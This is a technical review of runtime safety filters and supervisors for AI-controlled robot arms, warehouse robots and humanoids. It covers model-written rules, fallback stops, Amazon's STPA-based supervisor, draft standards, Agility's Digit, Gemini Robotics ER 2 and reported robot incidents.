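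In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) combine a written rule with a learned filter. The filter receives camera images and a constraint such as "avoid the milk box", so users can change the rule without retraining the filter. In a simulated pick-and-place task, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 percent of runs, but it also reduced task success from 100 to 40 percent. An explicit rule therefore helps only to the extent that the model can connect it to the camera images.

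Large vision-language models cannot yet reliably replace human labels. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether eleven of them could tell from images if a robot had disturbed a protected object. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56 percent of the disturbances. Another model detected 86 percent but also reported disturbances in 64 percent of the images that had none.

### Adding restrictions without removing any

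Designers can use model-written rules without relying on them, by keeping a fixed set of limits that no model can change. If A_fixed contains the actions that these limits admit, and R_i the actions that model-written rule i admits, the combined filter admits only

Â = A_fixed ∩ R_1 ∩ R_2 ∩ … ∩ R_n

Each new rule can shrink the set of actions the fixed limits allow but never add to it. A bad rule may stop useful work, but it cannot let the arm come closer to a person or hit harder than those limits allow. If Huang and colleagues had fixed the distance from ISO/TS 15066 as a minimum and allowed the LLM only to increase it, their short formula would have done no harm.

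*Progent* (2025) applies the same principle to software agents. An update can take effect automatically only if it permits no new actions; otherwise it needs approval. *AutoSpec* (2026), by contrast, learns safety rules that can include exceptions. An exception can prevent a false alarm, but a mistaken one can allow an unsafe action that the rule would otherwise block.

Rules added by a model should restrict the policy but not the fallback. Suppose a filter has to pull the arm back from an approaching hand, and the only way back passes over a laptop. If an LLM's rule against moving over the laptop also applied to the retreat, the arm would stay where the hand is about to be. Avoiding the hand has to take priority over protecting the laptop. Similarly, a protective stop must remain available even if braking hard would spill a cup.

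This arrangement causes needless stops. Four out of ten rules are unnecessary at the precision Brunke and colleagues measured, and any of them might put a forbidden column over the parts the arm has to reach. The learned filters in the maze refused 16 to 32 percent of safe actions. The system can drop the rules for a cup once the gripper has put it down, because this only returns the arm to the fixed limits. But if a vision model mistakes a full cup for a sponge, the system drops the spill protection too early.

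The arrangement also rules out one of the most attractive uses of a model, recognising when a limit is stricter than necessary. Huang and colleagues want to distinguish a certified operator from an intruder partly to avoid needless stops. Any speed gained this way depends on the model being right.

A model may tighten the speed limit for a held tool but not relax it, so designers have to choose which limit to start from. In the SARA shield example, the arm may move at 0.48 metres per second if a blunt tool could hit a hand, but at only 0.10 if an edge could clamp one. If designers start from the blunt limit and rely on the model to identify knives, the arm stays fast, but a knife that the model overlooks moves nearly five times too fast. Starting from the limit for edges makes that oversight harmless, but the arm must then carry even a plastic bracket at 0.10 metres per second wherever it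 could clamp a hand.

Starting with permissive rules is reasonable for the laptop, where a missed rule costs money. The strict limit for work near people's hands should be one of the fixed rules, and designers should lift it only on evidence that does not come from the model, such as the fact that the gripper cannot hold a blade.

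## Mobile and legged robots: supervisors for machines that cannot simply stop

The safety arguments for SARA shield and PACS assume that a stopped arm is safe. This is usually true for an arm on a pedestal, because brakes in its joints keep it from falling on anyone even without power, though it may be in the way. Robots that drive or walk through a building often can't be made safe just by stopping, so they need a different fallback. Finding one that engineers can verify is the hardest part of the design.

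### What happens after the stop

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when it loses power, but it may come to rest in front of a fire exit. Its load also limits how hard it can brake. Suppose it carries a shelf whose centre of mass is 1.2 metres high and 0.5 metres behind the front edge of its support. The shelf starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds

a = 9.81 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 4.1 m/s²

At 2 metres per second, the robot therefore needs at least 49 centimetres to stop, however good its brakes are.

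Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks. A robot lowering a crate onto a rack should probably finish the movement before it stops. The article recommends that factories define approved exit states for such cases and test them by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act.

A walking robot cannot stop at an arbitrary moment, because its body is usually moving relative to the foot that supports it. In a simple model of walking, a robot that moves at speed v with its centre of mass at height h comes to rest if it next puts its foot down at a distance

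x = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, this is 30 centimetres. If a box or somebody's foot is in that spot, the robot has to keep its balance some other way.

A humanoid must constantly correct its balance even to stand still. If one 1.7 metres tall and weighing 70 kilograms fell like a stiff, uniform rod from a lean of one degree, it would reach 45 degrees after about a second and a half. It would land with about 580 joules of energy, over 350 times the 1.6 joules that SARA shield allows for a blunt blow to the chest. It could land on anyone within 1.7 metres, so the 1.09-metre separation in the earlier example would be too short. A real robot with limp joints would crumple and come down sooner.

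When a safety filter blocks the VLA's command, an arm holds its position, but a humanoid with one foot in the air may fall. A filter for such a robot therefore needs a second controller that can balance the robot from every state in which it might have to take over.

### Amazon's hazard analysis

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes a supervisor for robots that carry shelves and items around warehouses at up to 2 metres per second. Negri, who heads Amazon Robotics' safety centre, presented the design at an MIT workshop in March 2026 as a framework still in development.

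The design comes from a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA start from the commands that controllers issue and look for situations in which a command would be dangerous even though every part works as designed. Many older methods start instead from parts that could break. STPA suits learned models because their mistakes usually happen without any part breaking.

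STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. For each command, they identify when giving, omitting or mistiming it would be dangerous. Finally, they work out how those situations could arise. Negri turned the results into eight safety requirements.

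One of the three hazards in Negri's analysis is a robot that has entered a restricted zone or cannot move. Halting therefore counts as a hazard, and the robot must always be able to move in normal operation. It must also stay farther from people than its braking distance. Within 2 metres of a person it must slow to 1 metre per second, and within 1 metre to 0.5 metres per second. The braking-distance rule does not account for the person's movement, though the speed limits make up for much of this.

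The analysis found nine unsafe control actions. In one, the robot fails to stop for a person within its braking distance. In another, it stops correctly but starts again too soon, with the person still 0.8 metres away, because the perception system's confidence has risen again. The table lists some possible causes of such errors.

| Scenario | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Another robot passes in front of the laser scanner | A person can step into a blind spot that lasts 67 milliseconds |
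| Workers wear yellow vests, which the training data did not cover | The perception system may misclassify them with high confidence |
| The colour of the lighting shifts | Accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 percent over three months |
| A zone designed for 20 robots holds 50 | The delay in the system grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds |
| Radio interference blocks an emergency stop command | The robot continues, because nothing tells it that a command is missing |

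These are hypothetical scenarios used in the analysis. In most of them, the robot has inaccurate information about its surroundings, but its hardware is intact. In the overcrowded zone, for example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 36 centimetres before reacting, compared with 4 centimetres under the original delay.

### What the supervisor does

The robot in Negri's baseline design can respond to a safety risk only by carrying on or making an emergency stop. The supervisor adds responses between these two. Its monitor checks for out-of-distribution inputs, gradual drift in the AI's accuracy, delays and failing sensors. A state predictor runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate the risk a short time ahead. A decision engine can then change the robot's operating mode, reduce its speed or order an emergency stop.

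When the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, drift or a degraded sensor, the robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second or less within two seconds. This lets it clear a doorway instead of stopping in it. A heavy robot can still hurt someone at that speed. A robot and shelf weighing 500 kilograms together have 62 joules of kinetic energy at 0.5 metres per second, so the robot has to stop before it touches anyone.

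The supervisor also requires the robot to confirm each safety command within 10 milliseconds, and resends the command up to three times if no confirmation arrives. This covers brief interference, but interference that outlasts all four attempts would still block the command, so the robot needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact.

Negri separates the supervisor from the AI by placing it on its own level, between the human operator and the robot's navigation system. The AI perception, path planner, motion controller and the robot's original emergency-stop logic are below it. The separation is only partial, because the planner still sends its path directly to the motion controller. The supervisor overrides the AI when it detects a problem but, unlike Wan and colleagues' gate, does not check every action beforehand. The slides also do not specify a separate computer or separate sensors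 for the supervisor.

The AI perception system is also still responsible for detecting people. If it misses a worker in a yellow vest, the supervisor helps only if its monitor flags the image as unfamiliar or the robot's original proximity check detects the worker.

The numerical requirements are targets, and some are loose for a safety function. The perception system has to detect 98 percent of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios. Suppose a person steps into the robot's braking distance once every 100 hours. If the system missed 2 percent of these events and no other safeguard caught them, it would fail dangerously once every 5,000 hours, 200 times as often as performance level d permits. Oddly, the target rises to 99 percent when a sensor has failed.

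The fallback must also work in at least 95 percent of interventions and create a new hazard in fewer than 2 percent. Negri envisions fleets of over a million robots. At one intervention per robot per day, a million robots could create almost 20,000 new hazards a day and still meet the target.

Negri concludes that the architecture satisfies all eight requirements, but this refers to the design. In March 2026, the analysis and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. If the robots ran around the clock, the pilot would provide 7,200 hours of evidence and the longer trial about 526,000. Even with no dangerous failures, the longer trial could show with 95 percent confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below 5.7 per million hours, while level d requires a rate below one per million.

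### A standard for robots that balance

Humanoids add the risk of falling, which the main industrial standards do not cover. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that actively balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial settings.

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots that rely entirely on a human operator to control their speed and direction. Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into an application.

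The text was a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026 it had become a committee draft, which the responsible committee reviews before a wider vote. In March 2026, the German standards body DIN began a project to adopt it. Until ISO publishes the standard, no humanoid can be certified to it. Makers can still have individual parts, such as safety computers, certified under existing standards, but this does not show that the complete robot is safe beside people.

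China is preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that covers testing, safety and ethics, among other areas, with a target date of 2028.

### How Digit's safety layer developed

*Built for the Real World*, by the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, reports that the third generation of the company's robot Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller. Stopping when messages fail is a sound rule for an arm such as the Franka, but on Digit the added safety layer created a new danger.

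Agility moved the safety logic into the robot in its next version. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a simple and robust industrial computer, now intervenes if the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. Digit also has a category 1 stop, in which the actuators keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit stops the same way if it loses communication.

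The PLC can order a stop, but some controller still has to balance the robot until the stop is complete. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Digit's movement control as a learned model. If the same model keeps Digit upright during a category 1 stop, the fallback depends on a learned component, which is what Simplex was designed to avoid. Agility does not specify in its account which controller balances Digit during a stop.

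The company considered these functions insufficient for work near people, so every Digit it has deployed operates behind physical barriers. It designed the next version, Digit 5, to work without barriers. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

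Kneeling is a sensible fallback because it lowers the robot's centre of mass and leaves less distance to fall. But the robot has to keep its balance while it kneels. If kneeling takes one second, a person walking towards the robot covers 1.6 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect people well before they come within reach, which may be impossible at a blind corner.

Digit 5 also moves AI into the safety function. In earlier versions, a barrier protected people whether or not the robot detected them. In Digit 5, protection depends on the robot detecting people, using an onboard NVIDIA computer. Agility acknowledges that this requires measuring how often the AI fails, detecting failures, and checking for drift after deployment. The company is helping to write ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469.

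A further layer will sit outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a handheld stop device and on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. Such systems could warn the robot about a person around a corner. They also mean that the robot again needs a safe response when the connection fails, and the onboard category 1 stop now has to provide it.

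### When the generative model orders the stop

Google DeepMind (2026) uses a generative model for more of the robot's control. Its Gemini Robotics 2, introduced in July, controls the whole body of Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2. On a spoken or written request, the robot walks to a table, picks up a watering can, carries it to a set of shelves and puts it in a bin. The model's output therefore affects the robot's balance as well as its hand movements.

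A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the steps of a task. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes how developers connect it to lower-level controllers, such as VLAs, which it can then call. According to The Robot Report, DeepMind said ER 2 can also detect people nearby, call safety tools, and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

This reverses the usual arrangement, because the generative model triggers the safety function. If the model fails to detect a person or to call the function, the stop never begins. DeepMind reports that ER 2 is its safest robotics model on benchmarks for following safety constraints and responding to nearby people. But a benchmark score does not give a rate of dangerous failures per hour, and TR 5469 offers no adequate method for using such a model as a safety function.

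ER 2 could still be useful as an extra source of stop commands, alongside an independent safety controller. An extra stop only delays an arm's work, but stopping a walking robot is harmless only if it can stop safely from whatever it is doing. The value of ER 2's stop commands therefore depends on the controller that carries them out.

The same question will arise with other robots. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models on its Atlas humanoids, initially for the car industry.

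### Unfenced work in late 2026

The table separates the functions already in use from those that companies have announced or offer to developers.

| Function | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Digit's onboard PLC, category 1 stop and control pendant | In use, but behind barriers |
| Detection of people by Digit 5, followed by stopping or sitting | Announced in September; the robot is due to ship in 2027 |
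| FORT Robotics' additional safety systems for Digit 5 | Announced in October |
| Stop commands from Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Available to developers; DeepMind reports benchmark results |

None of these entries is a certificate for a complete humanoid working near people. Claims Journal reports that Digit has operated for more than 65,000 hours in total. Those hours are useful evidence of the robot's reliability and how often it falls, but little evidence of how well it would detect and avoid people, because barriers kept people away.

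Agility expects Digit 5 to share space with workers at a safe distance, which it calls cooperative safety. This resembles speed and separation monitoring more than the close contact that SARA shield permits. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the expected date for unfenced humanoids within 18 months of October 2026, well before Koetsier expects the standards to be ready.

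### Incidents

People already stand close to humanoids at public shows, where industrial rules do not apply. In June 2026, *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reported that a humanoid had kicked a small boy in the abdomen during a martial arts performance in Xinjiang, China. The boy had leaned in while the robot, which local media identified as a Unitree G1, was doing a spinning kick. He reportedly escaped serious injury. The article also reported that another G1 had injured a child with its arm during a dance in March.

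*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers described the robot in Xinjiang as working "as intended". If so, the robot correctly carried out a programmed movement with a child in its path. The danger came from the lack of an effective barrier or protective stop, and a more accurate motion controller would not have removed it. Stopping the robot would also have required care, because it stands on one foot during a spinning kick.

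KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that a Starship Technologies delivery robot knocked down a parking attendant at a university garage in 2023. The allegation does not establish whether the robot failed to detect her, detected her too late or could not stop.

Legged robots also fall without any contact with a person. In October 2026, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). A stop command could not have kept the robot from coming down once it had left the ground.

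None of these reports traces an injury to a failure between a generative model and its safety layer, and there appears to be no well-documented case of such an injury. The clearest example of the layering itself causing a hazard comes from Agility, which reports that Digit fell when it lost contact with its external safety controller. The company mentions no injuries and does not say how many times this happened.
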